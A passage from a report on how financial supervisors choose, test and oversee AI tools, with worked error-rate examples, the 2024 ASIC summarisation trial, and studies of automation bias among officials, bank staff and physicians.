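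Asking staff across the authority where AI could help brings in ideas from the people who do the work, and grouping the ideas can show that several teams want the same search tool. But supervisors will naturally propose the tasks that take up most of their time, and errors in those tasks may be harmful. Ranking the proposals by benefit doesn't account for that harm, so the authority needs to assess risk separately.

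At the ECB, the mandatory operational risk assessment serves as this check, even for prototypes in the Virtual Lab, a cloud workspace where supervisors and data scientists build tools together. Assessing prototypes is useful because they can already process confidential data, and colleagues may start using their answers before anyone has decided that they should.

According to ECB slides on its plans for generative AI, a general approval identified no new risks, and each new use case will undergo a thorough risk assessment. The assessment of each use matters more than the general approval, because the same language model could translate a questionnaire or draft a sanction. Machado does not say what the assessment covers. To serve the same purpose as the four questions, it would need to cover plausible but wrong answers as well as security and system failures.

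Assessing every idea in the same depth could create a queue. Bains and colleagues suggest matching the level of approval to the tool's impact. The head of the business area could remain accountable for a low-impact tool, a coordinated team could handle intermediate cases, and a board committee could approve the most consequential tools before deployment. This should work as long as the person who wants the tool doesn't decide alone that its impact is low.

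Brazil's central bank gives its departments more freedom, encouraging supervision departments to develop their own proofs of concept with technical help from the IT department. A committee of representatives from key departments sets priorities and helps teams get data and staff. Since 2018 the bank has created about 40 proofs of concept, and ten have led to tools now in use. The other 30 or so may still have been useful, because a small trial can show that an idea doesn't work before the bank spends more on it. But experiments take up staff time, and without a committee two departments could easily build the same thing.

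Other authorities restrict AI to listed uses, such as detecting fraud in payment systems, analysing credit risk and sorting complaints. A list is easy to enforce, and reviewers can learn the weaknesses of a few tools well. But it goes out of date, and it may leave out useful applications that nobody in the central office knows about.

One authority that Boeddu and colleagues interviewed uses AI only for "microprocesses", such as summarising documents and taking minutes, to avoid large-scale errors. The BIS report similarly advises starting with non-critical internal processes. Boeddu and colleagues consider limiting AI to microprocesses useful only in the short term. This approach may also be riskier than it looks, because even a summary can influence an assessment.

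Restricting AI tools without offering an alternative may also lead some staff to use them secretly, and then nobody can organise a review of the output. The BIS report calls this "shadow AI" and suggests analysing network traffic to find it. South Africa's two main financial supervisors noticed early that staff wanted to use generative AI in their daily work. They concluded that this would be difficult to stop, and were concerned that staff might put sensitive data into outside tools. The authority that supervises banks and insurers therefore launched a trial of a commercial language model for authorised use.

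### The cost of refusing a useful tool

Authorities may be too quick to refuse AI tools, because a wrong output leaves a document that someone can criticise, while problems that a refused tool could have found go unnoticed. S&P Global reports that supervisors' focus on transparency, explainability and legal defensibility limits the types of models they can deploy.

Dohotaru and colleagues reviewed assessments of how countries comply with international principles for banking supervision. Most of the countries that had failed to establish effective risk-based supervision, in which authorities concentrate their staff on the greatest risks, had often overlooked or underestimated the importance of tools and technology. This doesn't prove that the lack of tools caused the failure, because these countries may have lacked the staff and money for either tools or risk-based supervision. But it gives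 supervisors a reason not to assume that refusing to use a tool is safe.

The Brazilian case shows what an authority could lose by rejecting an imperfect tool. The central bank supervises close to 1,900 entities, and its AI tools are particularly valuable for monitoring lower-risk ones that may not get priority for inspections. If it had rejected ADAM because the tool misses some bad loans, supervisors would have looked at only a small fraction of the three million exposures and missed many more bad loans. An authority should therefore use accuracy tests on real cases to compare the tool and its reviewers with what happens today, not with a perfect supervisor.

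An authority has to justify each use of AI by what it does for supervision. The industry's fast adoption of AI is a weaker argument. CGAP's *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion*, from a financial-inclusion partnership housed at the World Bank, cites a survey in which 65% of financial firms were actively using AI, and describes an "imperative" for authorities to adopt it too. Authorities need to understand what firms are doing, and using AI themselves may help, but a bank's customer chatbot doesn't make an authority's ranking tool more accurate.

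Refusing a tool is often right, especially where it would save little and could do great harm. The authority should still record why it refused. The BIS report recommends keeping an inventory of AI use cases to avoid duplicate projects, and an authority could also list rejected ideas there, with the reason and a review date. For example, an authority that rejected a document checker because it couldn't read scanned pages should reconsider when a new version can.

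## Testing a tool before supervisors rely on it

An authority can't tell from a vendor's brochure or a public ranking of language models whether a document checker reads scanned pages well enough for inspections. Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents*, distinguish benchmarking, which ranks models against each other, from evaluation, which determines whether a tool meets its users' expectations. The top-ranked model may still be too unreliable to draft findings, even though a mediocre one may be fine for translating newspaper articles.

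The authority therefore has to run its own test. It needs to measure how well supervisors alone, the tool alone, and supervisors using the tool perform on the same cases. If the results are good enough, the authority then does a shadow run, in which the tool works on live cases while supervisors still decide without it.

Before it sees any test results, the authority should write down how well the tool must perform. Otherwise, a team that has spent a year building the tool will probably find reasons to accept a score of, say, 82%.

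### Defining the task and its errors

The instruction "Summarise this auditor's report" is too vague to test, because two experienced supervisors could write very different summaries and both be right. For a report on a payment firm, a testable instruction would be "List every weakness the auditor found in how the firm protects customers' money, give the page for each, and grade the firm's compliance on the authority's four-point scale."

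A tool can get this task wrong in several ways, and the test should count them separately.

| Error | Example | How testers find it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statement | The tool writes that the firm reconciles its accounts daily, but nothing in the report supports this | Look for the basis of each sentence in the documents |
| Wrong citation | The statement is true, but the cited page is about something else | Open every cited passage |
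| Omission | The tool leaves out that the auditor had no access to one of the accounts | Compare the output with a list of points that experts drew up beforehand |
| Wrong classification | The tool grades the firm "largely compliant" when the criteria lead to "non-compliant" | Compare the grade with the experts' grade |
| Lost nuance | "No losses in the accounts we could examine" becomes "no losses" | Ask experts whether a colleague would draw a different conclusion from the output than from the report |

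A single score would hide these differences. A tool that is "90% accurate" may cite the wrong page one time in ten, which wastes a reviewer's time, or it may leave out one weakness in ten, which is worse because the reviewer sees nothing to correct. Developers also need to know which type of error they are dealing with, since a better search may fix omissions but won't fix a badly worded grading scale. Within each type, testers should mark the errors that would change how the authority treats the firm.

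### Drawing cases and setting reference answers

Test cases should come from the authority's own files, because a tool that handles tidy English reports may fail on a photographed appendix in Latvian. A random sample from the past year shows how well the tool would handle the ordinary workload. Testers should add more of the documents most likely to cause trouble, such as scans and long annexes, and report those results separately. They should also withhold some cases from the developers, because if developers adjust a tool until it passes every test case, its score on those cases is a poor guide to how it will perform on new ones.

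Old cases with a known outcome are especially useful for testing a tool. *Supervisory screening with large language models* (Perez-Cruz, Rishabh and Uchil, August 2026) presents a procedure that compares prospectuses for Additional Tier 1 bonds with the capital rules and ranks the differences for supervisors to consider. These bank bonds absorb losses when the issuer gets into serious trouble. In tests on documents from Credit Suisse and Yes Bank, the procedure found differences that later mattered in disputes over who had to bear losses. The researchers anonymised the documents, presumably because a language model might otherwise recognise the banks and draw on training data about the disputes. Any authority that tests a tool on famous failures has this problem. Two cases are also too few to show how often the procedure misses a difference, or how many harmless ones it ranks near the top.

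Experts then have to set the reference answers that testers will mark everyone's work against. Good answers to questions about published rules may already exist. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), a set of questions on EU financial regulation, uses the official answers of the EU's banking and markets authorities. An authority has to write the answers to questions about its own files. The assessment already in the file is not a safe substitute, because the supervisor who wrote it may have missed something, and the tool would then lose marks for finding it.

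Writing good reference answers takes some preparation. For *Ebisu* (2026), a benchmark on Japanese financial text, two experts with long industry experience used a five-point scale to label how strongly each response expressed agreement or refusal. They followed a guideline with criteria for every label, which the project had refined in trial rounds and extended with rules for ambiguous cases.

At an authority, two experts could write their answers independently before seeing the tool's output, and a third could settle disagreements. The first two experts' rate of disagreement is worth recording. If they give the same grade in only 85% of cases, a tool that matches the final grade 85% of the time may be about as consistent as an expert, and demanding 95% would make little sense.

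*FinRegQA-EU* marks each answer from one to five on each of four criteria: accuracy, completeness, topic coherence and citation quality. An answer with one substantive claim that is wrong or unsupported gets a three for accuracy, and an answer whose conclusion contradicts the official one gets a one. A language model awards the marks by following written instructions. This method can mark thousands of answers at low cost, but an authority that uses it should have experts mark a sample by hand to see whether they agree with the model.

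### Measuring supervisors and the tool separately

Next, supervisors who did not write the reference answers work through the cases without the tool, in the time they would normally have. Their results are the baseline for the other two measurements.

*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested twelve language models on Indian financial regulation and compared them with one university-educated reader who had no background in finance or law. The reader answered 48 of 60 questions correctly (80%), but only 9 of the 16 numerical ones. The best model scored 85%. Sixty questions are too few to show whether that model is better than the reader. The reader's 95% confidence interval was 68% to 88%, and none of the twelve models differed significantly from the reader after correction for multiple comparisons. By a standard calculation, reliably telling 80% from 85% would take roughly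 900 questions each if the reader and the model answered different questions, and fewer if they answered the same ones. An authority would also want several supervisors in its comparison, both new and experienced, because one person may be unusually good or bad.

The tool then reviews the same cases alone. Its results are easy to misread when the problem it looks for is rare. For example, 50 of 1,000 submissions might breach a rule, and the tool might find 90% of the breaches and clear 90% of the sound submissions.

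| | Breaches | Sound submissions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the tool | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Cleared by the tool | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The tool flags 140 of the 1,000 submissions, but only 45 of those, or 32%, contain a breach. The other 95 are false alarms. They outnumber the breaches caught because the tool wrongly flags 10% of the 950 sound submissions and correctly flags 90% of only 50 with breaches. It misses the other five breaches. The tool is right about 900 submissions, so a vendor could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy, but a program that cleared every submission without reading it would be 95% accurate, because only 5% contain a breach.

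The share of flags that are real breaches depends heavily on the mix of cases. If testers had used 500 breaches and 500 sound submissions, the same tool would have flagged 450 breaches and 50 sound submissions, and 90% of its flags would have been right. Testers often have good reason to include extra breaches, because 50 are too few to measure the detection rate precisely. A tool that finds 45 out of 50 could have a true detection rate between about 79% and 96%. But testers who add breaches then have to recalculate the number of false alarms for the mix that supervisors will face.

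If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen summaries and find no serious errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 1%. This is the upper limit at 95% confidence, because if 1% of all summaries had serious errors, the chance of drawing 300 without any would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. When a test finds no errors, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of outputs checked. An authority that produces 10,000 summaries a year could therefore have up to about 100 with serious errors, even if its test of 300 found none.

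This limit assumes that the checkers notice every error. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to about 2%. The limit also applies only to the mix of documents in the sample. If 30 of the 300 summaries came from scanned reports, the error rate for scans could still be almost 10%.

### Measuring supervisors with the tool

The most important measurement is how well supervisors perform with the tool, because that is how the authority will work after launch. Scores for the supervisors alone and the tool alone don't predict this.

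Suppose that supervisors who read all 1,000 submissions without the tool find 42 of the 50 breaches. The tool flags 45, so it looks better. The authority then asks supervisors to review only the 140 submissions the tool flags. About two in three are false alarms, so supervisors get used to dismissing flags and wrongly dismiss five of the real breaches. The authority now finds 40 breaches, two fewer than without the tool. If supervisors instead kept reading every submission and used the tool as a second check, they might find 48.

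The authority might reasonably choose the 40. At 20 minutes per submission, reviewing the flags takes about 47 hours, compared with 333 hours for reading everything, and supervisors could spend some of the time saved on other risks. But the authority can't make this choice sensibly if it thinks it is getting 45.

Testers can randomly split both the supervisors and the cases into two groups. The first group of supervisors handles one group of cases with the tool and the other without it, and the second group does the reverse. Nobody sees the same case twice, and differences in skill between the groups largely cancel out. Testers record the time each case takes and the errors left in the final assessment. If the authority hasn't decided how supervisors should use the tool, it can test that too, for example by letting some ask follow-up questions while others work with only the first answer.

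The cases that the tool gets wrong are the most informative. If supervisors who see the tool's wrong answers do worse on these cases than colleagues who don't, the tool is misleading them, and automation bias is a likely reason. A good tool may make too few mistakes for this comparison, so testers can add known mistakes, called seeded errors, to its output. Participants may also be more careful than usual because they know it is a test, so the authority should give them a realistic workload and treat the result as somewhat optimistic.

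This measurement is easy to skip because it is slow and expensive. Developers can run a tool on 1,000 cases overnight, but twelve supervisors who each spend half an hour on each of 40 cases need 240 hours in total, and they also have inspections to do. It may also seem unnecessary to anyone who assumes that a human check can only improve on the tool's score.

Banks have a similar gap. According to WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls*, only one in five banks surveyed used tools to formally monitor whether human checks on their generative AI were effective. The survey covers checks on systems already in use, so it is only indirect evidence about testing before launch.

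Prenio recommends involving the supervisors who will use a tool in testing and improving it, partly because this can make them more willing to accept it. They also know which mistakes would matter in their work. But an authority should want them to form an accurate view of the tool, which means trusting it less if it performs badly.

### The shadow run

Testing on old files can't reveal every problem. A firm may submit its next report in a new format, an amended regulation may not have reached the tool's document store, or the tool may become very slow at the end of the quarter, when all firms file at once. A shadow run exposes such problems before anyone depends on the output.

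During the run, the supervisors who make the decisions should not see what the tool produced, because the authority needs to know what they would have done without it. Experts then compare the supervisors' results with the tool's. They should examine all the important disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, because the supervisor and the tool can miss the same breach. The authority also needs a rule for cases where the tool finds something serious that the supervisors missed. It can't leave a bank's customers at risk to protect the test, so someone outside the supervisory team should read the serious flags promptly and have the power to pass them on.

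A few months are usually too short to measure how often the tool misses rare problems. If an authority receives 250 submissions every three months and 5% contain a breach, a three-month shadow run would include only about 12 breaches. A tool that detects 90% of breaches would find all 12 in more than a quarter of such runs. The shadow run therefore complements the earlier test on a larger set of old cases but can't replace it. The authority will also have to repeat some of these tests after the launch because the model and the documents change.

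### The Australian trial of 2024

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets, ran one of the few tests by a financial authority whose results are public. It tested whether a language model could summarise public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. ASIC hired Amazon Web Services (AWS) and ran the trial from 15 January to 16 February 2024. Going Concern's *AI Sucks at Making Regulators’ Jobs Easier, For Now* reproduces the trial report's summary, which describes three phases. The team selected a model, Meta's Llama2-70B, then experimented with it to improve its output, and finally assessed it.

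ASIC also gave the task, with similar instructions, to ten of its staff of varying seniority, according to a news report quoted in Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*. Five ASIC employees then scored the human and AI summaries without knowing that AI was involved. Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024) reported that the human summaries received 61 of 75 points (81%) and the AI summaries 35 (47%).

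The scores for individual criteria are more useful than the totals. *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* (Wright, 2024) gives three of them, each out of 15. For coherence and consistency, the AI summaries scored 10 and the staff summaries 12. For summarising the submissions' mentions of ASIC, the AI scored 5 and the staff 15, which accounts for 10 of the 26 points between the totals. For identifying recommendations on how to regulate conflicts of interest, the AI scored 5, but the staff scored only 8. If ASIC had tested only the model, it would not have known that its own staff found this part hard.

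interest.co.nz's *The Australian Securities and Investment Commission assessed if GenAI is good at* quotes the assessors' comments from the report, and these describe most of the errors in the table above. One summary contained analysis that was not in the document. Another missed much of the commentary about ASIC, including a passage under the heading "corporate regulator". The model wrongly classified legal professional privilege as a conflict-of-interest issue. It also listed recommendations from an attachment as if they came from the submission. One assessor found that it "didn't pick up the key issue in a nuanced way".

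Scoring the summaries point by point also showed that some of them contained misleading information, according to Information Age's account of AWS's draft report. This contradicts the general impression of ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, who told senators in May 2024 that the AI summary "wasn't misleading, but it was bland".

ASIC rightly measured people on the same task, hid the source of each summary and used separate criteria. The trial also had clear limits, some of which ASIC acknowledged. The team tested one model on one kind of document and, by ASIC's account, spent only a week optimising the model and its prompts. ASIC noted that specific prompts produced better output than generic ones, so more time might have raised the score.

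The blinding may also have been imperfect. After learning about the AI, three of the five assessors said they had suspected it. Assessors who recognise a machine's style may mark it more harshly. Asking them to guess the source of each summary before telling them would have helped.

The biggest gap in the trial is that ASIC never measured staff working with the tool. Emmanuelle Walkowiak, an economist at RMIT University, told Information Age that the trial did not assess how generative AI could support workers. The assessors generally agreed that the summaries could create more work, because someone would have to check the facts or because the original was clearer. They may well have been right about this model, but nobody timed the work to find out.

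### What tests from 2025 and 2026 show

ASIC expected future models to do better, and its scores for Llama 2 are now mainly of historical interest. More recent tests suggest that models handle questions with definite answers fairly well but still do less well when a question calls for judgement.

Ganum and Atashbar (2026), in *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?*, compared how advanced GPT models and International Monetary Fund economists analysed the Fund's country reports. For 2024, the models averaged 71–75% accuracy on ratings. Their answers to yes-or-no questions matched the economists' in 76–81% of cases. They struggled with open-ended questions that required a deep understanding of context.

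The models also tended to give higher ratings than the economists did, and their ratings varied less. If a tool graded banks the same way, the weakest ones would look closer to average. That could be a serious error in supervision, even though each grade might be only one step too high. An authority should therefore compare the average and spread of the tool's grades with those of its experts' grades, and check what share of the grades match.

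The 85% score on Indian regulation suggests something similar, but it doesn't directly predict how an authority's tool will perform. The models in that test were given the relevant passage with each question, whereas a supervisor's tool usually has to find the passage first and can fail to do so. On the other hand, the best-scoring model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small, fast model from 2025, and authorities can now buy stronger ones. Neither result is directly comparable with the 47% in the Australian trial, because the tasks and scoring were different.

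Authorities still rarely publish tests of their own tools. Prenio found that authorities cite inaccurate information as one of the two main challenges in bringing generative AI into supervision, but his survey describes what their tools do without reporting how often they are wrong.

*LLM-based IR-system for Bank Supervisors* (2025) comes closer to a full test. It describes and evaluates a search system for the joint teams that supervise large euro-area banks, though its author writes in a personal capacity and not for the ECB. After an investigation of a bank's internal model, the system uses the new findings to retrieve similar ones from the past and from other banks, together with the measures supervisors imposed. This could help teams treat banks consistently. A full test would have to establish whether the search misses relevant findings and whether teams that use it choose better measures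 than teams that don't.

Authorities publish little about their tests partly because they can't disclose banks' documents. But they could publish their test design, the number of cases and the error rates by type without naming any bank. ASIC's results came out after Senator David Shoebridge asked for the report. He welcomed the trial but told Information Age that departments should disclose such exercises routinely, without waiting for a Senate committee to request them.

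## Why reviewers miss errors in AI output

A supervisor with the right documents, enough time and the authority to reject a draft can still approve one that is wrong. Research on this problem began in aviation and healthcare, where people have relied on automated aids for decades. There seem to be no experiments on financial supervisors, so the evidence comes from studies of other public officials, bank employees, doctors and students.

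People sometimes follow a machine too readily and sometimes ignore it when it is right, although the term "automation bias" suggests only the first error. A good reviewer has to tell when the machine is right and when it is wrong, which is harder than being generally trusting or generally suspicious.

### Experiments with officials and bank staff

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants acted as members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher they saw a short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the score and others that consultants had, and told everyone that it was 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst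 written evaluation, so participants had to choose which to believe.

Most participants ignored the score. In the first two experiments, with 1,509 citizens in total, 11.1% let the lowest-scoring teacher go when the score came from an algorithm and 10.5% when it came from consultants, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, the figures were 4.8% for the algorithm and 8.6% for the consultants, so the civil servants trusted the algorithm less than they trusted the consultants.

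The researchers also looked for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it matches a stereotype. They gave the lowest-scoring teacher either a typical Dutch surname or a Moroccan one. Citizens let her go in 8.6% of cases if her name was Dutch and 12.3% if it was Moroccan. The difference was only just significant, and it was no larger for the algorithm than for the consultants. Civil servants let her go more often if her name was Dutch (8.3%) than if it was Moroccan (5.0%). Shortly before that experiment, the Dutch government had resigned over a scandal in which the tax authorities used an algorithm that considered nationality when selecting families for childcare benefit checks. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination, in which case the result may not hold at other times or in other countries. A supervisor might show selective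 adherence by accepting a harsh AI finding about a bank she already distrusts.

The absence of automation bias in these experiments gives an authority only limited reassurance. The experiments compared an algorithm with human experts, so people who trusted both too much would have shown no bias. The contradicting evidence was also right next to the score, whereas in the earlier example of the missing rule on late payments, it was in an annex that the supervisor had not opened.

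In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested people whose work is closer to financial supervision. The team, mostly from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan, and earned more if the chosen applicants performed well. One group had no AI advice. Another had advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality. A third had advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans, and the researchers warned this group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

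The professionals followed the two models at equally low rates. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. The advice still influenced their choices. They favoured women without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair model, and favoured men with the generic model.

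Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. But participants also followed the biased model as readily as the fair one despite the warning, which is more worrying for oversight. A reviewer who rejects good and bad outputs alike is a weak safeguard, even if she rejects them often.

### When people with AI do worse than one of them alone

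*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and people using AI. To make different tasks comparable, it expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results are spread. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

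People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The result depended heavily on which was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

One research team included in the analysis used the same set-up for several tasks. The AI alone was right 73% of the time at detecting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people with the AI. The AI alone was also right 73% of the time at identifying birds in photographs, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a supervisor who could not have assessed a model's calculations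 herself is poorly suited to review an AI assessment of them.

The type of task also mattered. Combinations of people and AI scored 0.27 below the better of the two alone in tasks where people chose from fixed options, and 0.19 above it in tasks where they created something, such as a text. The second figure comes from only 34 results and is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference still suggests that an authority should not assume a tool that helps supervisors write letters will also help them grade banks.

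These experiments mostly predate generative AI, but the pattern seems to persist. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search the literature and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage and warn that the agents may have missed studies or misread statistics. However, the overall result agrees with the earlier analysis, which makes a large error less likely.

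An authority can't simply remove the supervisor whenever the AI scores higher, because the authority still has to give a bank reasons for the decision.

### Doctors with a language model

Physicians resemble supervisors in some ways. They have years of training, work from incomplete files, and can do serious harm by missing something.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged, while the other half received a version in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six patients.

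Physicians given the unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half the cases contained an error, so if the other half were unaffected, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Using the tool was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial shows that professionals with recent training in the weaknesses of AI can still make mistakes by following its recommendations. It does not show whether the physicians would have done better without AI, because both groups had access to it.

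Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a tool that works much like a chatbot for regulations. It searched medical literature and answered questions on skin diseases with citations. The 46 physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw the tool's answer, judged whether its citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Out of 736 answers, they corrected 110 wrong ones and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

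In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the tool's was wrong. The physicians kept their answer in 31 of these. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no citation supported the tool's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the wrong answers with convincing citations may also have been more plausible for other reasons. But the difference is large, and many supervisory tools also show citations with their answers.

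The direction of these results probably applies to supervisors more than their size does. The physicians worked through short cases with known answers, whereas a supervisor may spend weeks on one bank and discuss it with colleagues. The bank will also object to a false finding, though probably not to a missed one. In the Pakistani trial, half of the recommendations in the flawed group were wrong, far more than an authority would accept from a tool in use. The results therefore give no basis for predicting that supervisors would lose 14 points, but they do give good reason to expect that some will accept wrong answers they could have corrected, especially when the contradicting evidence is not in front of them.

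### How errors get past a reviewer

People weigh a tool's past accuracy less carefully than one might expect when deciding whether to trust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss five difficult questions, mostly about science and logic, with a language model. The researchers instructed some models to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model arguing for right answers persuaded them 67% of the time and the model arguing for wrong answers 21%. When participants did not learn the correct answer, the figures were 38% and 48%.

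Participants tended to rely on the model from the start, and only evidence of mistakes made them rely on it less. This is a problem for supervisors, who may never learn that an assessment was wrong. Supervisors do know more about banking than the participants knew about these questions, which the researchers had chosen because people often got them wrong. Their knowledge should help with familiar subjects, but less with an unusual product or a new rule.

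Reviewers may also miss errors because errors are rare. A reviewer who has checked 200 correct summaries has little reason to expect an error in the next one and may read it less closely, even if she has an accurate view of the tool. Most experiments can't measure this effect because they include so many errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with a more realistic error rate. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%), and in 12 readings a pathologist adopted a wrong prediction and did worse because of it. This is encouraging, but the pathologists knew they were in a trial and did not have to stay alert for years.

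Fluent wording removes some of the usual signs of a bad draft. When a junior colleague has not understood a regulation, her text is often vague or awkward at that point. With a language model, correct and hallucinated answers can be equally fluent, confident and coherent, as Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) point out in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. Readers therefore need something else to alert them, such as a source that contradicts the text.

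Anchoring means that a first figure or draft pulls later judgements towards it, even if the reviewer changes it. A supervisor who would have graded a bank's controls 4 might see the tool's 2 and settle on 3. A log would record her override as active oversight, but the tool has still moved her grade. Similarly, a reviewer given a draft with five findings may improve those five without asking whether there should be a sixth.

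*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examines anchoring and automation bias among pathology experts who estimated what share of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells. The experts made an estimate, saw the AI's, and could then revise their own. In 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of an important threshold 67 times. Following the AI corrected an error in 29 of these cases and introduced one in the other 38, or about 7% of all assessments.

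In the same experiment, experts under time pressure did not switch to a wrong answer more often, but when they did switch, their estimates were further from the truth. There were too few cases to generalise beyond the sample. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises an older review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to attend to at once. For a supervisor, the obvious check to skip is the one for omissions, because it takes longest and skipping it leaves no visible gap.

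Of these mechanisms, blame for overriding a tool has the least experimental evidence, because participants in experiments don't have to answer to a manager if they reject an AI recommendation and a bank later fails. Interviews provide some indirect support. The 13 participants Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed after their experiment saw themselves as representing their employer, did not want to challenge its guidelines, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. If an authority's managers treat the tool's rating as the normal answer, supervisors with similar attitudes will probably go along with it. Experiments may therefore underestimate how often people defer to a tool at work.

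### Better tools and weaker reviews

Improving a tool can make its reviewers less effective, but the final output may still be more accurate. If a tool is wrong in a share *e* of its outputs and reviewers catch a share *c* of those errors, the share of outputs that remains wrong is *e*(1 − *c*), provided that reviewers introduce no errors themselves.

Suppose a tool is wrong in 10% of outputs and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so 2% of outputs are still wrong after review. The authority then buys a better tool that is wrong in only 2% of outputs. Reviewers now seldom see a mistake, so they check less closely and catch only 30% of the errors, which leaves 1.4% of outputs wrong. The last column of the table shows what would happen if an update made the better tool as unreliable as the old one and reviewers did not notice the change.

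| Per 1,000 outputs | Old tool | Better tool | Better tool after a bad update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by the tool | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 80 | 6 | 30 |
| Errors that remain | 20 | 14 | 70 |

The authority is right to buy the better tool, but its reviewers now catch only six errors in 1,000 outputs, compared with 80 before. If each review takes 15 minutes, checking 1,000 outputs takes 250 hours with either tool. That is about three hours for each error caught with the old tool and almost 42 hours with the better one.

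Reviewers can also change correct outputs by mistake. The better tool produces 980 correct outputs, and if reviewers wrongly change 1% of them, they add about ten errors while removing six. The authority would then do better without the review if all errors mattered equally. Some errors matter more than others, though, which could strengthen or weaken the case for review. The six caught errors might include one that would have led to an unjustified capital requirement. But the 14 that remain may be the most plausible ones, which supervisors and banks are also least likely to notice later.

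A low final error rate is therefore weak evidence that reviewers are catching errors. If they caught none, the better tool would still leave only 2% of outputs wrong, the same as the old tool with a good review. The reviewers' failure would become visible only after something like the bad update, when 7% of outputs would go out with an error.

### Can a review requirement make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee algorithms in government. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed tools. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by saying that an official makes the final decision, and if the decision turns out badly, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

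Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public or its representatives should then be able to review and approve this justification.

In the Dutch benefits scandal, tax officials manually checked the applications that an algorithm had flagged, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe. The data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' investigations were discriminatory. The manual checks did not prevent harm to thousands of families.

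One reply is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on the EU AI Act, links human oversight to accountability and empathy as well as to correcting biased systems. A bank that objects to a finding needs to talk to someone who can understand the objection and change the decision. This is a good reason to keep a person responsible, but it doesn't answer Green's worry that officials will be blamed for tools they can't effectively check.

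A second reply is that Green's first claim is too general. The skin specialists resisted wrong advice in 31 of 48 cases, and in the bird experiment people working with AI did better than people or AI alone. Reviewers can catch errors in some tasks and under some conditions, so a requirement for human review can work. This weakens the case against oversight but supports Green's demand for evidence, because an authority can't know without testing whether its own task is more like the one with birds or the one with hotel reviews.

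Defenders of oversight could also say that without a legal requirement, some agencies would use the same flawed tools with no review. They may be right, but Green's proposal would cover those agencies too. Public approval is the weaker part of the proposal when applied to financial supervision. If an authority published everything about a tool that ranks banks for inspection, banks could learn how to avoid inspection. The authority could still ask an independent internal body to approve the evidence and publish a summary.

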